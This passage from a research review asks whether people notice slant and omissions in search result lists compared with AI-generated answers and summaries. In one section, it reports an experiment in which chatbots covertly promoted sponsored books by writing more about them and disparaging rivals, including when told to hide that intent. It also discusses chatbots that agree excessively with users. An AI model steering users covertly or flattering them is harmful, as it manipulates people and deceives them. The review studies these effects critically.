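Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate the two. They showed 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. The two sides alternated fairly evenly in the least biased order, while the top five results all took the same side in the most biased order.

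Draws and colleagues found that the average change in attitude was about the same whatever the order. They calculated that the data were 8.6 times more likely if order made no difference than if it did, and concluded that order effects are unlikely to explain the search engine manipulation effect.

However, their main analysis measured how far people's opinions moved but not in which direction, so a one-point move towards zoos counted the same as a one-point move against them. A biased ranking could push people in opposite directions without changing the average distance moved.

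Draws and colleagues found signs that people's views shifted toward whichever side was ranked first. With the most biased order, people moved 0.50 points in favour on a seven-point scale if the supporting pages came first, and 0.17 points against if the opposing pages did. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it fits what people clicked on. Supporting pages made up 74% of the results they opened when those pages came first and 32% when opposing pages did.

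Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers of results from each side, opinions did not depend on which side was ranked first. Ranking therefore probably changes opinions mostly by affecting which results people read.

Draws and colleagues also asked people how diverse the results were, and the ratings didn't vary with their order. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people missed the bias, because every page had five results on each side, so anyone who read all the titles would have been right to rate the pages as equally diverse.

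Wang and Liu (2024) ran a better test in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, recruiting 1,321 people who already had an opinion on zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networks. In one version of the results page, the top six results all agreed with the participant and only two of the ten disagreed. Another version had five results on each side.

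Only 27% of people who saw the slanted page opened results from both sides, compared with 93% of those who saw the balanced page. Yet the slanted-page group rated the diversity of the results they had opened slightly higher, at 5.37 out of 7 compared with 5.21, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Wang and Liu asked all participants directly about diversity and report the answers of everyone, including those who saw the balanced page, whereas the Kadoodle papers give no awareness rates for their control groups. Wang and Liu's result is what one would expect if d′ were close to zero. However, their participants weren't very attentive, spending an average of between 10 and 16 seconds on each page they opened. Some may also have taken "diversity" to mean a variety of websites rather than opinions.

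This is hard to reconcile with the 50% of people who noticed the slant on fracking. The results may differ because Wang and Liu's slanted pages matched their readers' views, while Epstein and Li had screened out anyone with strong views. People may be slower to notice bias in results they agree with. Wang and Liu also found no overall difference in attitude change between more and less biased sessions, so their pages may have had less influence of any kind.

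Draws and colleagues cite a study in which people searched for health information while thinking aloud. They seemed to look for the majority view among the results, but weren't aware of being influenced by the order. A list also lets readers count how many results take each side, which a single text doesn't allow. This could help or mislead them, since six links on one side can look like a consensus.

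### Searches that return what people already think

Ranked search results can be one-sided because of the query. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In the narrow search effect, people choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, the engine returns pages that match those terms, and beliefs change less than they would with broader results.

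People have a weak but consistent tendency to write search terms that lean toward what they already believe. When people wrote a search term to learn about topics such as caffeine or nuclear energy, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The correlations between the direction of the terms and prior beliefs ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. In a study where people picked a food or drink they were unsure about, only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they thought.

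Search results can change people's opinions and choices. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' opinions of nuclear energy were then 1.39 standard deviations apart. For crime rates, the gap was 0.29 standard deviations. In another study, 52% of Dutch students who had looked up the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had looked up the risks.

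A study by Leung and Urminsky comes unusually close to testing omission in a list. They asked 674 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and to write their own search term. Without participants knowing, the search engine ignored the term and returned the top ten Google results for either the food's health benefits or its health risks, so a neutral question could return a list that concentrated on one side. People's beliefs moved towards the side they were shown, and they rated the two kinds of list as similarly useful and relevant.

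In a later study with 770 people, on whether thinking declines with age, participants also rated a deliberately balanced list no better or worse than the results for their own search terms. Ratings like these suggest that one-sidedness doesn't bother people much. They don't show whether people notice it, since someone could find ten articles on the risks of coffee useful and relevant while seeing that they are incomplete.

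People also showed no sign of correcting the problem by searching again. In a study of 130 people, half did a second search after seeing their first results. If they had realised that those results were narrow and broadened their terms, their final beliefs should have depended less on their original ones. But the correlation between original and final beliefs was 0.73 for people who searched twice and 0.58 for those who searched once. The difference wasn't significant, and the sample is too small to prove that follow-up searches never help.

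Prompting people before they searched worked better. When they first considered how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs, the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups was 0.87 points, compared with 1.67 for people who got the question only afterwards. Brenner and colleagues achieved roughly the same improvement by asking about the missing side of a court case. Some of the bias remained in both cases.

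The effect also occurs with generated answers. Leung and Urminsky repeated four of the topics using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answers that acknowledged the opposing view. The gap between the two groups on nuclear energy was 0.50 standard deviations, much smaller than with Google. The gap on gas prices was about the same (0.53 with ChatGPT and 0.54 with Google), and the gap on crime rates was larger (0.53 with ChatGPT and 0.29 with Google). These were separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that either format reliably protects people from a one-sided question.

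### Slant is easier to see than absence

Nearly all of these experiments moved items down a list or outnumbered them, but did not remove them. When the order favoured Gillard, the pages that supported Abbott were still on Kadoodle, and participants could reach them by clicking a page number at the bottom of the screen. The "bothered" question therefore measures whether people notice a slant, a pattern in the results they can see. An omission may leave no pattern. Each of six links praising Gillard is a clue to the slant, but ten gardening pages that never mention clover look like ordinary gardening pages.

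Participants had also read biographies of both candidates, or a paragraph of about 100 words for each side of the argument, a few minutes before they searched, so they could compare a one-sided page with what they had just read. Someone looking up weeds hasn't been given a paragraph about clover to compare the results with. People therefore probably notice missing entities in a list at rates well below the 25% to 50% for plainly slanted pages.

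The mismatch is smaller for viewpoints. Participants spent most of their time on the first page of results, and an argument on page five is effectively missing for anyone who never leaves that page. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how often people notice that a list gives only one side of a dispute, when they already know the dispute has two sides.

None of these studies removed a named option from every result and asked people whether anything was missing. The closest test is still the one that used a fault tree with branches removed.

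## How often people notice gaps in generated answers

Nobody appears to have tested the fourth premise directly by removing the same item from a result list and from a generated answer, then counting how many people notice in each case. Huang and colleagues compared the formats over 11,000 queries but ran no user study, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether users would notice the differences.

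Existing experiments each cover part of the comparison. Some deliberately left information out of generated answers but didn't compare those answers with ranked search results. Others compared the two but introduced a slant instead of an omission, and a slant is easier to notice. The experiments also asked participants different questions, from rating diversity to describing any complaints they had.

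### Workers who knew what to look for

In autumn 2023, Łajewska and colleagues prepared three answers to each of ten questions, deliberately leaving gaps in some. The first gave several viewpoints equal space, the second mentioned several but developed only one, and the third presented only one. Twenty-seven crowd workers each rated one answer per question, for a total of 270 judgments.

One question was about how the Watergate scandal affected Richard Nixon's legacy. The balanced answer covers the damage and Nixon's partial recovery in later years, when people credited him for his work on civil rights and diplomacy. The lopsided answer covers nearly nothing but the damage, with half a sentence on his creation of the Environmental Protection Agency. The single-view answer covers only the damage and ends with a phrase about one of the "most Shakespearean and disgraceful episodes" in presidential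 history. All three answers read smoothly and are about 70 words long, slightly shorter than an average AI Overview.

Both flawed answers omit Nixon's later recovery. The half sentence about the agency is about his time in office, so it only suggests that there is another side, somewhat like the single opposing link in a masked list.

Workers rated each answer on four-point scales for the diversity of its viewpoints, how clearly it presented them, and its balance. The ratings reflected the gaps, with a medium effect for diversity and clarity and a small effect for balance. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users can recognise incomplete answers.

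This result overstates how often people would notice gaps in everyday search. Workers responded to the same questions after reading each generated answer, so from the second answer onwards they could read with diversity in mind. The researchers also acknowledge that they made the gaps easy to detect. They checked the candidate search questions with experts and dropped any whose balanced answer didn't seem diverse enough or whose single-view answer seemed too balanced. Some of the search questions also made gaps obvious. One asked for the pros and cons of labelling genetically modified food, so an answer that gave only one side was visibly incomplete.

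The comments suggest a lower rate of noticing than the ratings do. After rating each answer, workers had to explain their satisfaction with it in their own words. Of the 270 answers, 180 had one of the two flaws, and 64 comments mentioned a lack of diversity, so at most 36% of the flawed answers drew that complaint. Another 25 comments mentioned bias and 22 mentioned imbalance, though some of these may have come from the same people. Of the 64 complaints about diversity, 21 came with a high satisfaction rating, so noticing the flaw didn't always matter to the workers.

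In a companion study, 96 workers made 960 judgments of answers that were either correct or contained planted errors. For example, one answer recommended the Penedès region of Catalonia to a hiker who likes Malbec, which the region doesn't produce. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users can't recognise such errors. That is a little too strong, because their results table shows that errors had an effect on perceived correctness (p = 0.014), though a tiny one.

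The difference between the two studies makes sense, because spotting the Malbec error takes some knowledge of Spanish wine, while anyone can see that an answer gives only one side of a disputed question. By that reasoning, a missing entity is more like the Malbec error than the Watergate gap, because a reader has to know that clover is an option to notice that an answer lacks it. The omissions in these studies were viewpoints, not named options.

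### One spoken answer or six

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested slanted answers rather than answers with gaps. Its results can still be compared with those for ranked search results, because the same laboratory asked the same "bothered" question in its ranking experiments.

In the first two experiments, Americans read about the candidates in Australia's 2010 election on Kadoodle, and some of them saw an answer box above the results. The boxes openly favored one candidate, and one began with "Julia Gillard is the better candidate."

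In the third experiment, 1,138 people asked Dyslexa, a simulated voice assistant, one, four or six questions about the candidates in Australia's 2019 election. The slanted answers all favoured the same candidate, except in two groups where the second answer favoured the opponent to disguise the slant.

| What people saw or heard | People in slanted groups | Reported a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted list | 208 | 19.7% |
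| Slanted list with a slanted answer box | 213 | 27.2% |
| Balanced list with a slanted answer box | 119 | 19.3% |
| One spoken answer | 142 | 4.9% |
| Four spoken answers | 153 | 23.5% |
| Four spoken answers, one of them opposing | 156 | 5.1% |
| Six spoken answers | 145 | 40.7% |
| Six spoken answers, one of them opposing | 154 | 7.1% |

(The paper also gives 12.5% for the balanced list with a box. The table uses 19.3% because it comes with a count, 23 people out of 119.)

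People were more likely to complain about a slanted list when a slanted answer box appeared above it, though the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). This is the opposite of what would be expected if a confident answer at the top of the page made people less alert. A slanted box above balanced results drew about as many complaints as a slanted list alone.

None of the 58 people who saw the balanced list without a box reported a bias, so the complaints about the box probably didn't come from a general tendency to complain. Counting that zero as half a complaint gives a d′ of about 1.2 or 1.5, depending on which of the paper's two figures for complaints about the box is right. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 58 had no box to complain about. Even if the higher figure is right, four in five people who saw a box that openly named the better candidate didn't complain about it.

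The voice assistant results are more informative. The share of people who reported a bias rose from 4.9% after one answer to 23.5% after four and 40.7% after six, although the answers were equally easy to follow. A single answer gives people little evidence of bias. If someone asks who wants a stronger relationship with the United States, the voice assistant, Dyslexa, might reply that Scott Morrison does, while Bill Shorten wants more trade with Russia and China. That could be true, and people can see a pattern only after several answers favour Morrison.

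These rates are also close to those for lists. The rate was 40.7% when all six answers favored one side, within the range of roughly 20% to 50% for plainly slanted lists. It was 7.1% when one of the six answers favored the other side, compared with 8.6% in the online experiment where one of the first six links did. The match is rough because the experiments differ in election, year, and whether they used speech or text. Still, it suggests that the number of separate items people can compare matters more than whether those items are links or sentences.

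On this evidence, a generated answer is at a disadvantage mainly because people usually see it alone. Someone who reads one answer and leaves is in the 4.9% condition. Someone who asks a chatbot five follow-up questions is closer to the 40.7% condition, provided all the replies lean the same way and none contains a token opposing point, though real answers often do.

### Noticing and resisting

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* also reports that noticing the slant protects people from slanted answers but makes them more susceptible to slanted lists. Among people who heard four slanted answers, support for the favoured candidate rose by 21.7% among those who noticed the slant and by 75.0% among those who did not. Among people given only a slanted list, it rose by 68.8% among those who noticed and by 39.5% among those who did not.

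The significance tests behind these comparisons are wrong. They treat the rise in support as if it were a share of the people in the group, which it isn't, and one small group had a rise of 300%. Working backwards from the published percentages gives the actual votes:

| Group | Net votes gained, people who noticed | Net votes gained, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted list | 11 of 41 (27%) | 34 of 167 (20%) |
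| Four spoken answers | 5 of 36 (14%) | 42 of 117 (36%) |
| Six spoken answers | 19 of 59 (32%) | 31 of 86 (36%) |

The difference for the list could easily be due to chance. The difference after four answers looks real, although 23 of the 36 people who noticed had backed the favoured candidate from the start, which left fewer to win over. The difference almost disappears after six answers. It would be strange if noticing protected people after four answers but not after six, so the evidence that it protects them is weak. The evidence that lists make noticing backfire is also weak.

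In the product experiment by Wang and colleagues, people said they preferred the customer reviews but often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them. People who think a summary barely affected them will find it hard to correct for its gaps.

### Sponsored books in search and in chat

The closest thing to a direct test is a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The system secretly designated a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. One group used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. Another used a chatbot that showed five books at a time in a carousel, with the sponsored one first and the original descriptions unchanged. In other groups, the chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books.

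Afterwards, the researchers asked people directly whether they had perceived bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Between 10% and 12% of people in the search group reported steering, and about the same share did in the chat group with the unchanged descriptions, so switching from search to chat made no clear difference.

This is not a test of prose against lists, because the chat window showed a carousel of five books, which is also a short list. There was also little for people to notice, since 22.4% of the search group chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

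Most of the reports in the search group were probably guesses. Of the books that suspicious people named, 24.4% were sponsored, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Counting the reports would therefore suggest that about one in nine search users detected something, when hardly any of those users had.

When the chatbot promoted sponsored books in its own words, 61.2% of people chose one and 22.3% reported being steered. Those who reported it were mostly right about which books were promoted, since about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book and 14.6% reported being steered. Of the books those 14.6% named, 68% were sponsored. There was no equivalent search list for comparison, because a search page can't promote a book in its own words.

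When the chatbots could choose how to promote a sponsored book, they wrote 67 more words about it on average than about the others. They often gave the rivals perfunctory descriptions or added warnings about them. Both habits were more strongly correlated with people choosing the sponsored book than praise for it was. Salvi and colleagues compare this to "selective neglect". They didn't control which methods the chatbots used, so the link may not be causal.

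In this experiment, the summary gave the demoted book one dull sentence, so a curious reader could still see the book and ask about it. Omitting the book would remove that sentence too. It seems unlikely that more people would notice an omission, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Slant that agrees with the reader

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, removed viewpoints from a system's sources and then asked people whether it was biased. They collected 47 documents on each of three American disputes: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities, and student debt. Each set had 18 documents supporting the proposal, 20 opposing it and nine neutral. A neutral chatbot, based on GPT-4, could draw on all 47. The slanted versions could use only the neutral documents and those from one side, which they were instructed to favor.

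The 223 participants rated how far the system was biased against their own view or towards it, with 3 as the neutral point.

| Chatbot | Average rating | Compared with the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the reader | 3.28 | p = 0.13 |
| Neutral | 3.05 | – |
| Disagreed with the reader | 2.64 | p = 0.001 |

People could tell a chatbot that disagreed with them from a neutral one, but they didn't clearly distinguish one that agreed with them from a neutral one. A plausible explanation is that a supporter of universal health care, for example, knows the arguments for it and can see when they are absent, but may not know the opposing arguments well enough to notice when those are missing.

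The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the two p-values suggest. The disagreeable chatbot's rating differed from the neutral chatbot's by 0.41 points, and the agreeable chatbot's differed by 0.23. The gap between those two differences is about one standard error, so it could well be due to chance. The slanted chatbots also had a slanted tone, and people may have reacted to that rather than to the missing documents.

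People's follow-up questions point the same way, though. With the neutral chatbot, questions that fitted a person's existing view outnumbered those that went against it by 16 percentage points. With the agreeable chatbot, the margin was 43 points, so people asked more about the side they were already getting than about the side that was missing.

An earlier part of the study, with 115 people and balanced sources throughout, compared a search page with two versions of the chatbot. The average rating was 3.02 for the search page and 3.15 and 2.94 for the chatbots, so people trusted both formats about equally when there was nothing to detect. This allows a comparison of false alarms, but the slanted part of the study did not include a search page, so it can't show whether people notice omissions more often in search results than in chatbot answers.

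*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) also suggests that a chatbot's excessive agreement is hard to notice. Participants talked to either a standard or a personalised chatbot, then rated how excessively it had agreed with them. On a nine-point scale, the average was 4.6 for the standard chatbot and 4.4 for the personalised one, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). The paper interprets the ratings as a sign that more than half of the participants noticed excessive agreement, but that count includes everyone who chose 5, the neutral point. Participants sensed that their opinion and the chatbot's had moved closer together, but greatly underestimated by how much.

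Ranked lists don't obviously protect readers here, since Wang and Liu's participants also seemed to miss a slant towards their own opinions. Whether people notice a slant may depend as much on whether it matches their opinions as on the format.

### Summaries that make a dispute look even

A summary can mention every side and still leave out how many people support each one. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussion threads on political topics. They tested two kinds of AI summary, one describing the discussion in prose and the other giving the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

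The prose summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less as a result. The percentages instead pushed people further towards the majority than the comments alone did.

A summary can misrepresent a discussion without leaving out any viewpoint. If it gives each camp one sentence, readers can't tell how many people hold each view, while someone scrolling through the thread can get a rough count. Reddit Answers may cause the opposite mistake when it turns a varied discussion into something like a consensus. In both cases, each sentence of the summary can be accurate, and readers have no reason to suspect that it misrepresents how opinion is divided.

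Readers whose summary left out the proportions may not have been worse off. A majority in a comment thread is poor evidence about a political question, and the people who saw the percentages followed the majority. The experiment measured perceived balance and opinions, not how often people noticed that the proportions were missing. It also compared two kinds of summary with plain comments, not with search results.

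### Experts with Google for comparison

In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) found far more awareness of one-sidedness than any of these experiments did. They held 90-minute video sessions with 21 people who had a doctorate or were working towards one. Each person ran the same queries through Google and one of three answer engines (YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity) while thinking aloud. Nineteen of the 21 mentioned that the generated answers were one-sided.

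That seems inconsistent with the 4.9% who complained about a single spoken answer, but these participants were experts, and the researchers were interested in whether they perceived bias. Each participant also saw a Google page for the same query, so they had something to compare, like the students who read about two cars instead of one. The queries on disputed topics were also one-sided, such as "Why should zoos exist?", and the participants had just rated their own opinions on those topics.

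Narayanan Venkit and colleagues later ran automated tests on the three engines and found that between 50% and 80% of the answers to charged debate questions were one-sided.

Repetition also matters. If each person saw six answers on disputed topics and had a 30% chance of noticing a problem with each, the probability of raising it at least once would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, which is close to 19 out of 21. The result is therefore compatible with experts overlooking most of the one-sided answers they read. It shows that people can notice one-sidedness in generated answers under good conditions, but it doesn't establish how often they notice it per answer. It suggests that having two formats side by side may help, but doesn't show that the list was better at revealing its own gaps.

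### Prompted and spontaneous noticing

None of these studies strictly measured spontaneous noticing, because all of them prompted people with a question. The mildest question was whether anything had bothered them, and by that measure 4.9% noticed a slant in a single answer. That figure could be too low or too high for the same reasons as the figures for lists.

How often people notice gaps when prompted varies between studies. When researchers asked workers about the diversity of viewpoints, the workers' ratings tracked the gaps. But when Salvi and colleagues asked book buyers directly about steering, more than three-quarters reported none, even after a chatbot had openly pushed certain books. The diversity question named the feature to inspect, whereas people asked about steering had to work out what form it might have taken. The workers also answered immediately after reading 70 words,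 while the book buyers answered after a whole shopping session.

No one has randomly assigned people to different questions about the same generated answer, so the existing studies can't separate the effect of prompting from how obvious each flaw was. The best reading is that people can often tell that a short answer omits a viewpoint when asked to look for missing viewpoints, but that few will report it otherwise. No study has measured how often people notice a missing product or treatment, with or without prompting, but the fault-tree experiments suggest they would notice it less often.

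An experiment comparing how often people notice omissions in generated summaries and in ranked results is missing, but looks practical. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) showed 4,927 American adults identical information as either generative or traditional search results, and measured trust. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) compared ten links, an AI Overview and a chat assistant on health questions, and found that people gave fewer correct answers when the Overview was wrong. It measured whether people adopted errors. Neither study measured whether they noticed missing information.

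To test whether people notice gaps, researchers could simplify the clover experiment to one list and one summary, and ask participants an open question before a direct one.

The sample would have to be large because the rates are low. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between noticing rates of 5% and 10% needs about 430 people per format. Adding equally large groups who see the complete versions, to measure false alarms, brings the total to around 1,700. The 27 workers who judged the Watergate answers or the 144 people who read the discussion threads would have been far too few, but the book experiment recruited more than 1,700 people in under three weeks of data collection.

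## Whether users look beyond the generated answer

Someone who doesn't notice that an answer leaves out clover may still learn of it from a link further down the page or from a second search. Unnoticed omissions would matter much less if most people followed such links or searched again, but the fifth premise is that few do. There is better evidence on this than on whether people notice omissions, because software can record what people click but not whether they suspect something is missing.

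### A month of browsing by 900 Americans

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the browsing in March 2025 of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which (18%) produced an AI summary.

People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits to those with a summary. They ended their browsing session more often after a page with a summary (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

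Pew's figures don't show that summaries reduce clicking, because Google doesn't add summaries at random, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of search. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten or more. In the search audit that accompanies *Human Trust in AI Search*, 49% of questions got a generated answer, but only 4% of searches for a particular website did. People looking for a website will usually click on it, while people asking for a state's motto may not need to click anything.

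Pew also didn't record the pages people saw. It reran their searches in April and sorted them by whether a summary appeared then. Some searches will have ended up in the wrong group, which would normally make the groups look more alike than they were.

The delay probably lowered the click rates too. Pew counted a click only if the next page someone visited was among the links it collected in April, and it collected at most three links from each summary. If someone clicked a result that had since dropped off the page, Pew would have counted them as leaving Google for an unrelated site. The true click rate for links in summaries may therefore be above 1%, but even 3% would be small.

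In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for query length and wording and for each person's habits. The gap remained, though they stress that this doesn't establish a cause. Their estimates also suggest that the size of the gap depends on the query. A summary was associated with roughly half the odds of a click for a short keyword search, but only about a quarter lower odds for a ten-word question. Long questions are the searches most likely to get a summary, so comparing 8% with 15% probably overstates the difference for them.

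### Hiding the Overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed these problems with an experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension and used Google as usual for two weeks. For 396, the extension changed nothing. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

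The two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google generated an Overview for about 42% of them. The table shows how often people went on to an outside website, excluding clicks on adverts.

| Type of search | Clicks per search, Overview shown | Clicks per search, Overview hidden | No click, Overview shown | No click, Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google generated an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
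| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 | – | – |
| No Overview (nothing to hide) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, by Agarwal and Sen, gives 39.8%. The last row is a check on the method. The extension had nothing to remove from those searches, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often, and they did.

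Pew's figures imply a similar reduction of 40%. The click rate was 15% without a summary and 9% with one, including the 1% who clicked a link in the summary. Both rates are much lower than in the experiment, partly because Pew had to reconstruct the pages, while the extension could record each click directly.

The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. That doesn't prove that moving an Overview down would restore the clicks, since Google may position Overviews differently for different questions.

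People who saw Overviews made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, and hiding the Overviews didn't significantly change that number. This means people didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

Agarwal and Sen also tried a third condition, in which the extension sent 295 people to AI Mode for every query. They made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches by people using Google as usual. Many left the study early or installed other software to escape AI Mode, so this result is only suggestive.

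### Most people open one page or none

In the same experiment, people rarely read widely from a list of results either. When the extension hid the Overview, 54% of searches still led to no outside page, and the other 46% averaged 1.3 clicks (0.61 divided by 0.46). With the Overview visible, only 28% of searches led to an outside page, but those averaged 1.4 clicks. The Overview mainly affected whether people clicked at all, and hardly changed how many pages they opened once they did.

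This limits how much the links can make up for an omission. If three results in ten mention clover and people choose at random, at most 18% would find it by clicking when there is no Overview, and at most 11% when there is one. The Overview keeps about seven readers in a hundred from finding clover, but more than 80 would have missed it anyway.

When the extension hid an Overview at the top of the page, about four-fifths of the extra clicks on ranked results went to the first three. Results in seventh place or lower together gained only about 0.01 clicks per search. If the pages that mention an unusual option, such as clover, rank eighth, ninth and tenth, hiding the Overview would help almost nobody find them by clicking.

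Clicks don't measure everything people learn from a list, though, because some will see clover in an extract without opening the result. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen measured what people read on the results page. An Overview at the top pushes the extracts down, so it could also reduce what people learn from them, and the click figures would then understate the loss.

Some evidence also points the other way. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) discusses findings that link the use of language models with "greater individual exploration". That is an association, so it may only mean that curious people are more likely to use chatbots.

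### Whether the question was already answered

Fewer clicks are no loss if people found what they wanted to know in the Overview. This must be true of many searches, especially short factual ones. Breaking down Agarwal and Sen's results by query type would be the best way to find out how many, but they have not yet done this.

In Agarwal and Sen's survey, people with and without Overviews gave almost identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the experience of searching. But people can't take into account information they don't know they're missing. In the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, people who had read half the arguments were as content with their information as people who had read them all. One would therefore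 expect equal satisfaction whether the extra pages visited by people without Overviews added nothing or added information that the other group didn't know it had missed.

People who clicked through after seeing an Overview spent about as long on the sites as people who had seen none, and were about as likely to leave immediately. If Overviews replaced only quick look-ups, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. This also suggests that Overviews do more than save people pointless visits, though a mixture of effects could produce the same averages.

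The reduction in clicks also varied between people. Hiding the Overview added 0.28 clicks per search among people who were comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 among everyone else. It added 0.32 for people over 37 and 0.18 for younger people. Whether an Overview contains the answer shouldn't depend on the reader's age or comfort with AI, although these groups may ask different questions. The effect didn't clearly differ between people who said they trusted AI information and those who didn't.

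### Learning from the same facts

Reading several pages might be useful even when a summary contains the same facts. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Its theory is that people learn less deeply from summaries because they don't have to find and combine sources.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the designs. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice as if for a friend.

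Two later experiments ruled out simpler explanations:

- To hold the facts constant, the researchers let 1,979 people type one query and gave everyone the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT.
- To hold the company constant, they compared Google's ordinary results with Google's own AI Overview, this time for advice on a healthier lifestyle.

Across the experiments, people who used summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and more like other people's. They still reported learning less when the summaries included live web links.

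According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people then rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar result from another study, in which people researching with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine but seemed to engage with the subject in less depth.

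The experiment with identical results is the most informative about learning, but it doesn't test the effect of omissions, because the summary included all the core facts. It does show that a summary can be a poor substitute for the pages behind it even when it leaves out nothing important. The finding that people's advice became more alike is more relevant to omission, since a remedy missing from a shared summary is likely to be missing from everyone's advice.

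In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) writes that using a chatbot "feels like effortless learning", but people who read summaries said they had learned less. This fits poorly with the idea that fluent answers create a false sense of completeness. The students who watched polished lectures, by contrast, thought they had learned more than they had. Someone might feel that they learned little from a summary and still believe there was little else to know, but the experiments don't seem to have tested this.

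The experiments also have some common weaknesses. In the first ones, participants advised an imaginary friend, although later ones used topics that mattered to the participants themselves. Their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so those who read a summary had little reason to look beyond it.

### Checking an answer that is wrong

Errors are easier to study than omissions, because researchers can see whether people end up with the right answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to choose cars for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, they had to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without linking to sources.

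People with the language model took an average of 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. On the first four tasks, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% with the language model and 92% with the search engine).

The fifth task included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the model often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On this task, 93% of the people using search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the model.

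Of the 51 people with the model, 30 asked a single question before deciding. The model gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 accepted it. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all chose correctly because they had asked simpler questions, which the model answered correctly, not because they had caught a mistake. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check the measurements.

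People rated the two tools as equally reliable but liked using the model much more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1). This fits Agarwal and Sen's finding that satisfaction ratings are a poor indicator of what people have missed.

The experiment probably exaggerates how helpless people are today. It took place in 2023 with a model that is now very old, and the tool provided no links, so people could check an answer only by asking the same tool again. The search engine also had an advantage because it often led people to ready-made pages comparing the two cars.

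In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to prompt more checking. They used GPT-3, an even older model, because it provided a probability for each piece of text. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For one group, it also highlighted the more probable measurements in green.

| Highlighting | Correct on the difficult task |
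|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The improvement came mostly from people asking follow-up questions. Among those whose first question compared both cars in full, 15 of the 31 who saw highlighting asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't. People seem willing to look further if something on the screen gives them a specific reason to.

However, highlighting can flag only what an answer states, such as a doubtful figure for cargo space. If an answer about weeds lists three remedies accurately but leaves out another, clover, a well-calibrated system would mark the whole answer green.

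### Citations and trust

Nearly all AI Overviews have links that readers could use to check them, but links can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral had people rate answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They averaged ratings of how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was into one trust score from 1 to 7.

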